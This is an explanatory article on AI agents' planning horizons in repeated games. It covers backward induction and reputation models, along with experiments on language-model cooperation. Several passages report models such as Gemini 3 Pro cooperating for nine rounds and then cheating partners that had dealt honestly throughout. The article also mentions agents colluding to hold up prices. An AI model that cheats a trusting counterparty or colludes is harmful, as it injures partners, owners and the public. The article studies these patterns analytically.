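# Planning horizons of AI agents in multi-agent deployments

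## What a planning horizon is and where an agent's horizon comes from

An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account when making a choice. The idea is older than AI and also applies to a person saving for retirement or a firm deciding whether to keep a promise to a supplier. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as writing text, such as sending offers, placing orders and editing files. In a multi-agent deployment, several such agents, often working for different owners, deal with one another, and their horizons strongly influence how they treat each other. Honest dealing usually means giving up some benefit now for a later one, which an agent that counts only its immediate payoff has no reason to do.

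Suppose two manufacturers use many of the same parts, and every Friday their purchasing agents arrange to swap crates of surplus stock, one from each firm. Neither firm can open the crate it receives until its own has left. An agent can send sound parts or rejects that its firm would otherwise scrap. The sums are too small to justify legal action, so an agent that sends rejects can be penalized only by what the other agent does on later Fridays.

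*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, but reports that such agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders. The failures it describes include conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when the public would rather they competed. A long horizon can guard against conflict, but it can also help two sellers keep to an inflated price, so a longer horizon is not always better for everybody else.

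### The weekly swap as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that one Friday's swap brings an agent's firm the following payoffs, in thousands of euros.

| | Other agent sends sound parts | Other agent sends rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **This agent sends sound parts** | 3 | 0 |
| **This agent sends rejects** | 5 | 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that experimenters most often use. Sending sound parts is "cooperating" and sending rejects is "defecting". An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). The game on a single Friday therefore has one Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own), in which both agents defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Taking turns at cheating is also worse than mutual cooperation,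 because each firm gets 5 one week and 0 the next, an average of 2.5.

Repetition changes the calculation because an agent can now base its choice on what happened on earlier Fridays. Two strategies of this kind are common. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects forever.

If the other firm's agent plays grim trigger, a crate of rejects brings 5 this Friday and at most 1 on every Friday after it. Over ten Fridays that makes at most 14, against 30 for sending sound parts throughout. An agent that counts all ten Fridays therefore has good reason to cooperate. With the same partner and payoffs, an agent that counts only the first Friday compares 5 with 3 and ships the rejects. However, an agent that knows the tenth Friday is the last can earn 32 by cooperating until then and cheating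 on the tenth. Game theorists apply the same reasoning from the last round back to the first, which they call backward induction.

### Four quantities called a horizon

Writers on repeated games and on AI agents use "horizon" for at least four different things.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the weekly swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game length (T) | The rounds an interaction lasts, whether or not the agents know the number | A contract for a year of Fridays: T = 52 |
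| Continuation probability (δ) | The chance that another round follows the current one | Either firm may drop the arrangement, and it survives each week with probability 0.98: δ = 0.98 |
| Look-ahead depth (k) | The steps an agent examines before choosing, counting the current one | An agent weighs this Friday and the next two: k = 3 |
| History length | The past rounds an agent can see when it chooses | An agent has a log of the last eight swaps: 8 rounds |

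An agent with k = 1 or δ = 0 counts only the current round's payoff and is usually called myopic.

An interaction with continuation probability δ lasts exactly n rounds if it continues n − 1 times and then stops, which happens with probability δⁿ⁻¹(1 − δ). Averaging n over these probabilities gives an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. A δ of 0.5 means two rounds on average, 0.9 means ten, and 0.98 means fifty. Fifty is close to the 52 swaps in the year's contract, but under the contract the number left falls with each swap. At its forty-first swap, an agent under the contract has twelve left, counting that one, while an agent under δ = 0.98 still expects fifty, as it does at every swap it reaches.

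Mathematically, δ acts as a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this one's. A payoff due in n rounds is worth δⁿ of its face value, because δⁿ is the chance that the round takes place. If the firm also prefers money sooner, and values next week's euro at 99 cents, the two factors multiply. Since 0.98 × 0.99 is about 0.97, the agent should behave as if the arrangement had about 34 Fridays to run instead of 50. How high δ must be to sustain cooperation is a separate calculation, which depends on the payoffs and on how the other side punishes.

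History length belongs on the list, although it points backwards, because a present act has a future consequence only if somebody can later see the act. Even if the two firms trade for decades and one agent carefully plans years ahead, its partner's memory can limit it. If the partner starts each Friday with no record of earlier Fridays, it cannot retaliate, and the planner will correctly conclude that cheating will have no later consequences.

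The four quantities vary independently, so one can be long while another is short. Suppose an agent has a 52-week contract (long T) but is instructed to get the most out of each shipment (k = 1). Against a partner that plays grim trigger, it collects 5 on the first Friday and 1 on each of the other 51, for a total of 56, while steady cooperation would have brought 156. Another agent might have a complete log of five years of swaps with a supplier that its owner will most likely drop next week. With δ at 0.2, the expected length is 1.25 rounds, so there are almost no decisions left for which the agent could use the log. An agent can also plan too far ahead. If it works through twenty rounds in advance and the arrangement ends after three, it gains nothing from planning the last seventeen.

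### What sets the horizon of a deployed agent

The people who configure a language-model agent fix most of these quantities, often without thinking of them as horizons at all.

An agent's horizon comes first from its prompt. If the agent is prompted to minimize the cost of a single order, its objective has k = 1, even if the owner cares about results over the whole year. If the prompt includes the number of rounds, the agent knows T. Otherwise it has to guess, and its behavior depends on the guess. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees for one week. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain, and Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. No human stepped in after that, an arrangement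 Anthropic does not recommend for real use. The agents posted listings, haggled in plain language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

Some of the instructions implied a planning horizon. One employee wanted his agent to come across as nice and "not a haggler" because the other side would be his coworkers, whom he would still be dealing with after the market ended. Another told his agent to lowball from the start. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once it adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This is some evidence that instructions in a prompt affect an agent's behavior less than their writer hopes. It is weak evidence about horizons, though, because Anthropic measured one week's sales and prices, and any goodwill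 a gentle agent earned among colleagues would have shown up later.

The model did affect prices. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice in four parallel runs of the market, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. The employees barely noticed the difference and rated deals by either model as equally fair. This matters for any strategy built on retaliation, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the injured side must know that it got a bad deal.

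Project Deal was also a one-round game for most pairs of agents. Its 69 agents could form 2,346 pairs but made only 186 deals, so the same two agents probably seldom traded twice. An agent could not ship defective goods either, because the employees delivered the goods themselves. The remaining sources of a horizon matter more for two purchasing agents that deal with each other every Friday.

One source of an agent's horizon is its budget. An agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Operators usually cap the number of steps, the time, or the number of tokens, which are the fragments of words that models read and write. The cap limits the length of the game. An agent with thirty steps for a negotiation cannot go through forty offers, and if it can see the step counter, it can identify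 its last offer. A limit on output also restricts how much reasoning the model can write out before it acts, and therefore how many future rounds it can work through explicitly.

The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits history length. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens. If one Friday's messages and paperwork come to 5,000 tokens, the window holds 200 Fridays, or nearly four years of swaps. At 50,000 tokens a week, it holds twenty. Filling the window once costs $8 at the ordinary input price, or $0.20 if the provider has already cached the text. An operator therefore has a reason to pass along only the last few weeks, and an agent's history length may depend on how much the operator chooses to spend.

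When a session ends, the model loses whatever was in its context. If each Friday's swap runs in a fresh session, the agent has a history length of zero even though the two firms have traded for years. Unless the prompt mentions further Fridays, the agent may also have no sign that there will be any. Persistent memory solves part of this problem by letting the agent write notes to a file or database and read them at the start of the next session. Tit-for-tat needs only the other side's previous move, but an agent trying to tell a dishonest partner from an unlucky one needs a good deal more.

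The continuation probability, δ, is the quantity the configuration controls least. It depends on whether a cheaper supplier turns up, whether either firm changes its plans, and how long the model remains available. TecAdmin gives Fable 5.2 a retirement date no earlier than 9 November 2027, and if a firm has to replace the model behind its agent, the new one may treat an old partner differently. An agent can act only on the δ it infers from its prompt or from the record, which may be far from the true value.

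The remaining source of an agent's horizon is training. A model learns tendencies from its training text and from the rewards its developers gave it, and these affect how much weight it puts on later rounds when the prompt doesn't specify a horizon.

### METR's "time horizon"

A planning horizon is different from the better-known "time horizon", which measures how hard a task an AI model can manage. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes time horizons for leading models. It pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time, and finds the working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier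 AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure is human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

The latest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

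A longer time horizon does not show that an agent plans further ahead when dealing with other agents, because METR's tasks contain no other agents. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and gives the need to deal with other people as one reason the figure does not carry over to whole jobs. Each Friday's swap takes a few minutes, but the swaps are linked because the partner remembers earlier ones. A software task has no partner that remembers how the agent behaved last week and penalizes it for that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of the time horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with stronger reasoning and tool use. An agent can improve in all of these and still consider only the current round's payoff.

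The two measures are partly related. METR's typical multi-hour task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried. An agent that loses track of what it has tried would also struggle to carry out a plan over fifty Fridays, so a long time horizon removes one obstacle. But the agent may still give the later Fridays no weight. There is also some reason to doubt that the skill will transfer by itself. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, training by reward, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. A firm that sends sound parts in March may not learn the value of having done so until the autumn.

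## Interactions with a known last round

Under a fixed-term contract, two agents have the clearest possible planning horizon because both know how many rounds remain. Game theory predicts that if they are self-interested and reason perfectly, they will not cooperate even once. People rarely behave this way, and language models vary widely in their behavior.

### Backward induction over ten Fridays

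Suppose the two parts manufacturers sign up for exactly ten Fridays, both agents' prompts include that number, and the firms will never deal with each other again. The payoffs are the same as before. Each firm gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Backward induction starts with the tenth Friday. There is no later round in which a partner could retaliate, so the agents face the single-Friday game and both send rejects, whatever has happened before. On the ninth Friday, each agent can work out that the tenth will bring 1 to each side regardless of what it does now. Only the ninth Friday's payoffs depend on what the agents do now, so both send rejects again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier Friday, back to the first. Each firm earns 10 over the contract, although steady cooperation would have brought 30.

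If the agents start from cooperation and each improves on the other's plan in turn, they also end up cheating every Friday. Against a partner that will first cheat on the tenth Friday, an agent earns 28 by waiting until the tenth too, and 30 by starting on the ninth (8 × 3 + 5 + 1). The partner then does best by starting on the eighth. Each change brings a small gain to the agent that makes it, but together the changes reduce each firm's total from 30 to 10.

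The derivation needs strong assumptions. Both agents must know T, know that the other knows it, and care only about the payoffs in the table. Each must also be sure of the other's reasoning, to a depth that grows with the length of the game. To cheat on the tenth Friday, an agent only has to prefer more money to less. To cheat on the ninth for the reason above, it must also know that its partner will cheat on the tenth. On the eighth, it must also know that its partner knows the same about it, and by the first Friday it needs nine levels of such knowledge. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

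*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the last round, T, is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Why people cooperate anyway

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept T known but relaxed the assumption about rationality in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, agent A believes there is a small chance p that agent B can play only tit-for-tat. B is in fact an ordinary agent that wants as much money as possible.

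B can now profit from A's doubt. Real tit-for-tat never cheats a partner that has just cooperated, so if B does this once, A knows that B is not a tit-for-tat player. By backward induction, both then cheat in every remaining round, and B gets 1 in each. With n Fridays left, including the current one, cheating earns B at most 5 now and n − 1 afterwards. Imitating tit-for-tat keeps A uncertain, and with enough Fridays left that is worth more to B than a single payoff of 5.

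A also has a reason to cooperate. It can send sound parts until B cheats and send rejects from then on. If B plays tit-for-tat, A collects 3 on every remaining Friday. If not, A gets 0 once instead of 1. The possible gain grows with the number of Fridays left while the possible loss stays at 1, so even a small p can make cooperation worthwhile early on.

With the payoffs of the weekly swap, the formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that B imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds if p is 10% and 602 if p is 1%. The number of rounds in which anybody cheats has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on T, so in a very long game cheating takes up only a small share of the rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that the limits are loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows for cheating in the last ten rounds, although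 the players should cheat only in the very last. The formula therefore guarantees little for a contract of ten Fridays, or even 52, although cooperation could last much longer than the guaranteed minimum.

Cooperation survives until near the last round as long as it is not common knowledge that B is an ordinary agent, even if A knows it. Suppose A knows but B is not sure that A knows. B still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A, and A pretends to be deceived because A does better that way. Two firms' language-model agents will seldom have common knowledge of each other's motives, so the condition is plausible for them.

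The kind of doubt matters, however. If A suspects only that B gets some extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, and B has no such doubt about A, both players defect in every round. If both players have this doubt about each other, cooperation becomes possible, but they may still defect in every round.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model on human players and judged it a good predictor of the players' behavior. The broadest human evidence comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which re-analyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and added a new one at New York University. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 complete games of known length, each against a randomly chosen partner.

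Embrey and colleagues compared games of different lengths by how confident a player must be in a partner for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Over ten Fridays, an agent that plays grim trigger expects 30p + 9(1 − p), and one that always defects expects 14p + 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/17, so cooperating is better for an agent at least 6% confident. The threshold is 20% over four Fridays and 1% over 52. The students played four versions of the game, with two lengths and two sets of payoffs. The harsh payoffs made the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated larger.

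| Version | Confidence needed, by their formula | Students cooperating in round 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 rounds, harsh payoffs | 85% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| 8 rounds, harsh payoffs | 39% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 4 rounds, mild payoffs | 42% | Mostly 40–60% |
| 8 rounds, mild payoffs | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

The two versions in the middle of the table need about the same confidence, although one is twice as long and takes twice as many steps of backward induction to solve. Students opened with cooperation about equally often in both. A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, rather than by making backward induction harder for people.

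With practice, most students settled on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a planned round as long as their partner did too, and defecting from then on. After the first ten games, cooperation in the last round was infrequent in all four versions. In the eight-round version with mild payoffs, the most common round for a first defection, excluding round 1, moved about one round earlier with every ten games. Cooperation therefore unraveled from the end, as backward induction predicts, but very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulation, some cooperation remained in the early rounds of this version, but in the other three it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative students sped up the decline only slightly, which counts somewhat against the idea that a few committed cooperators, like the tit-for-tat player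 in the 1982 model, keep cooperation going.

### Language models that know the number of rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics. The models did about as well as one another in competition and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

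Most of the games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, included the full record of earlier rounds, and gave the current round number and the total. The options had neutral labels such as J and F so that models could not choose based on which name sounded nicer. Sixteen mostly small and cheap models played each other, themselves and a set of scripted opponents, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, which followed rules such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defecting, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

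The round-by-round figures combine results from ten-round cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a game with a shared resource that players can exhaust. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
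| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of cases in the tenth and final round, compared with the 10–20% that Affonso gives as typical for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated slightly more, at 58.9%, but Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round, so this pattern does not hold for all Claude models. The Opus models referred to fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in round 10. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply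 backward induction. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54–67% of choices in rounds 2 through 9, then always defected in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also fell to zero, from a lower starting point. The Gemini 3 models' reasoning often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then shifted to "defect" in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building of the 1982 model. A simpler description also fits the numbers. Against a scripted tit-for-tat or grim-trigger player, which never defects first, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Finding this strategy takes one step of backward induction, and an agent has no reason to take a second step unless it expects its partner to defect in the tenth round as well.

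GPT-5 Nano cooperated in no more than 2.7% of choices in any round. Full backward induction and myopic play both lead to defection in every round when the end is known, so this result can't show which one the model was using. Affonso favors the myopic explanation, that the model treats each round as a separate decision.

### What the averages hide

Most of the fall in the Claude models' cooperation after round 1 probably comes from their opponents rather than from a loss of patience. Of the thirteen scripted players in the prisoner's dilemma, three open by defecting and one chooses at random. If the rest open by cooperating, a model that cooperates first and then copies its partner will cooperate in about 73% of second rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 70.8%.

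Claude Opus 4.6's average cooperation rate of 57% in round 10 also depends on its opponents, and the same behavior against a different mix of scripted opponents would have produced a different average. Across the whole experiment, the model's partner had cooperated in the previous round before about 72% of its choices. If that share also held in round 9, and the model seldom forgave a defector, then in round 10 it cooperated with roughly three-quarters of the partners that had just cooperated with it. The sample is also small, with 41 cooperative choices in 72 games, which leaves a margin of error of about eleven percentage points either way.

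Gemini 3 Pro defected in all 61 of its tenth rounds, so it must have defected even against partners that had cooperated throughout. Its last-round defection is therefore the best supported of the three patterns, though only against scripts. No frontier model played another model in this experiment, so it doesn't show how a Claude agent and a Gemini agent would play a last round together.

The newest models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which developers have since replaced. Applying the results to newer models would be risky, because successive models from one developer can differ greatly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8.3% of choices and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%.

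### Counting down or recognizing the kind of game

A model that cooperates more when a game has no fixed end might be calculating the value of future rounds, or it might have learned from its training text that people cooperate in open-ended games. Teo (2026) tries to separate these explanations in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using six sizes of one open-weight model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

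The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In each round, a player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens a round, compared with 20 if no one contributes. By backward induction, a self-interested player contributes nothing in any round. Human groups typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time. In the St. Gallen sample that Teo uses for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Qwen's contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every model size.

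Teo then changed how the prompt described the ending. One version announced ten rounds. The other said that there was no fixed end and that after each round the task would continue with probability 0.8. The 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more with the uncertain ending. The smaller models and the models without instruction training contributed the same in both versions.

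The direction of the effect agrees with theory, since a 0.8 chance of another round is high enough to make full contribution an equilibrium. However, the expected length at that chance is only five rounds, half of the ten announced in the other version. An agent that considered only the expected number of rounds would have contributed less.

For the last round, Teo added a sentence to the prompt saying that the round was the final one. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is), and Teo treats the exception as noise. He concludes that the model recognizes a game as "finite" or "indefinite" and cooperates as much as it learned to in training for that type of game, without counting down the rounds. In level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps they reason about one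 another, this means the model picks a level at the start and stays there.

Other results in the draft support part of this. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the other players would contribute, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token they contributed, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. So the model can respond to other players' contributions, even though its own do not decline over the rounds as people's do.

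The final-round test has weaknesses. The sample prompt in the appendix describes a ten-round task, lists two past rounds and then announces the final round. If the models received prompts like this, they could reasonably have ignored the announcement because it contradicted the rest of the text. The prompt also limits the response to a number, which leaves little room to write out a countdown, whereas Affonso's models could explain themselves before choosing.

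Affonso's results fit the category reading only in part. Gemini 3 Pro behaved differently in rounds 9 and 10 although both belong to the same finite game, so its position in the game must have affected its choices. But it showed no sign of reasoning backward from the end. Its cooperation rate was 55.7% in round 3 and 54.1% in round 9, by which point an agent reasoning backward should have begun cooperating less. "Last round" may be one more category that the model recognizes, helped by a prompt that states the current round. A better test would give the model the total number of rounds but leave it to work out the current round from the record.

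Teo suggests that the two studies differ because backward induction appears only in models larger than his. Size can't be the whole explanation, though. He describes Affonso's models as collapsing to defection in the last round, which is true of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1. But Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were among the strongest models in that sample, mostly kept cooperating. A model's ability to work out that it can safely cheat in the last round appears to be separate from its disposition to do so. The two studies also used different games, opponents and answer formats, any of which could explain some of the gap.

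### Choosing an agent for a fixed-term contract

Suppose a firm is choosing an agent for the ten-Friday contract, and the other firm's agent plays tit-for-tat. The three patterns have the following results, in thousands of euros.

| Agent's conduct | Its own firm earns | The partner earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperates for nine Fridays, cheats on the tenth | 32 | 27 |
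| Cheats from the first Friday | 14 | 9 |

An agent that behaves like Claude Opus 4.6 puts its owner at risk mainly in the last round. If it cooperates throughout and its partner cheats on the tenth Friday, the firm gets 27, only 1 less than if its own agent had cheated too. The possible loss grows if the last delivery is larger than the others, so an owner should avoid leaving the most valuable shipment until last, or should pay for it only after inspection. The owner also can't rely on the agent to be honest every time, since on the estimate above it would cheat a cooperative partner on the tenth Friday in about one case in four.

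An agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro earns the most in the table, but it earns the extra 2 by shipping rejects to a partner that has dealt honestly for nine weeks. The owner may then face a legal claim or lose other customers who hear about it. The payoffs in these experiments don't include such losses, and an agent that has only a prompt's payoffs to go on won't consider them unless the owner mentions them. Because the agent cooperates for the first nine rounds, the owner has to test it on a complete contract, including the announced last round, to see the problem. If the firms might renew, the tenth Friday may not be the last round, and the owner should say so in the prompt.

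An agent that behaves like GPT-5 Nano shows that it is uncooperative on the first Friday, so an owner can detect the problem in a short trial. It is unsuitable for contracts of any length that depend on mutual trust, because its firm earns less than half of what it would earn with a cooperative agent.

A firm might try to protect itself with a penalty that still applies after the final delivery, so that even the last round has a consequence. In the human data Teo uses, letting players fine each other after each round raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. With the Qwen models, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. This may be partly because the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a fine of zero. Still, a firm should check that its partner's agent responds to a penalty clause before depending on one.

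Upgrading an agent's model can also change how much it cooperates. Affonso gives the example of a company that upgrades its procurement agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini after the agent has built good relations with suppliers. Cooperation in the tests was 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini.

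## Interactions that may go on

Most business relationships have no announced end date. If the two parts manufacturers keep swapping crates every Friday until one of them finds a better arrangement, each swap may be followed by another, so backward induction has no final round to start from. Whether two self-interested agents can cooperate then depends on how likely another swap is.

### How likely the next Friday must be

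Suppose both agents play grim trigger and the arrangement survives each week with probability δ. An agent that always sends sound parts earns 3 this Friday, 3 next Friday if there is one, and so on. Weighting each payoff by the chance that its round takes place gives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that sends rejects today earns 5 at once and, as before, at most 1 on each later Friday:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

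Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The result also follows without the algebra. Cheating gains the agent 2 today (5 instead of 3) and loses it 2 on every later Friday (1 instead of 3). Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the agent expects fewer than one later Friday on average, and at δ = 1/2 it expects exactly one. For other payoffs, the threshold for δ is the one-time gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per later round. Each week the arrangement survives, the agent faces the same comparison, so cheating never becomes more attractive.

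Tit-for-tat deters cheating less because it forgives sooner. An agent facing it can cheat every second Friday and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which yields more than steady cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. If δ is below 1/2, no strategy can make steady mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because no punishment is harsher than cheating forever. The weekly swap, with δ = 0.98, is far above both thresholds.

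Even above the threshold, as under a fixed contract, cooperating is better only if the agent is confident enough that its partner plays grim trigger rather than always cheating. The confidence needed is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 100% at δ = 1/2, 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9. The last two figures match those for fixed contracts of four and ten Fridays, the expected lengths at those values of δ.

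### What the folk theorem allows

The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more on average than it could secure against a hostile partner. In the weekly swap, that amount is 1 per Friday, which an agent can secure by cheating every time.

Steady cooperation, at 3 each, passes this test. So does an arrangement in which firm A cheats every second Friday and firm B keeps cooperating, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B's agent has a reason to accept this if the alternative is 1 per Friday for good, and grim trigger can hold both sides to the arrangement if δ is at least about 0.85. For the same reason, two competing sellers can keep to an inflated price in equilibrium. Both firms cheating every Friday is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ.

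The folk theorem therefore permits cooperation but does not predict it. Two agents that defect in every round at δ = 0.9 may be reasoning well if each expects the other to defect. Below the threshold, however, an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no good reason to keep cooperating, so experiments there are the most informative about whether a language model takes account of δ.

### Tournaments with random endings

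Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the weekly swap. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. These probabilities correspond to δ = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the last is below the threshold. A match also stopped after 30 rounds, a limit that about 5% of matches would reach at δ = 0.9.

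Six of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten scripted strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and strategies with better average scores received more copies in the next phase. The seventh tournament had 20 players, 12 of them language models, and added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

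| Models | δ | Google model | OpenAI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9 | 63.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 47.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 0.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 2.2 | 95.7 |
| The same two, with a random player put back in each phase | 0.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
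| The same two and Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9 | 92.5 | 95.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its choices in the last of these tournaments.

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as theory predicts for a self-interested agent. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99% of the time at δ = 0.9, 98% at 0.75 and never at 0.25. Its overall cooperation rate was lower at 0.75 than at 0.9, probably largely because of its opponents. Erratic scripted players survived all five phases at 0.75, whereas selection removed some of them at 0.9, and a model that retaliates will cooperate less against such players. At δ = 0.25, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and the other 8 were a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting.

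GPT-4o mini seemed to respond to δ in the wrong direction, cooperating most when the future mattered least. When a partner cheated it and the match went on, it defected in return about five times out of six, so Payne and Alloui-Cros overstate the case when they describe its play at δ = 0.25 as a collapse into unconditional cooperation. Matches at that δ last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A model that opens by cooperating and retaliates afterwards will have a very high cooperation rate because it seldom gets a chance to retaliate. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to open with cooperation, and selection eliminated it by the third phase.

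Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, and a chance result in an early phase changes which opponents a model meets later. The models were small or cheap even in 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The gap between 2% and 96% at δ = 0.25 is too wide to be due to chance in a single run, but small differences elsewhere in the table may be due to chance.

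### What the models wrote about the horizon

The model had to write a short rationale before each move, 31,949 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random 10% of these and had two language models label whether each mentioned the length of the match or the chance that it would end. The two labelers agreed on 84% of the sample and found such a mention in roughly three-quarters of it.

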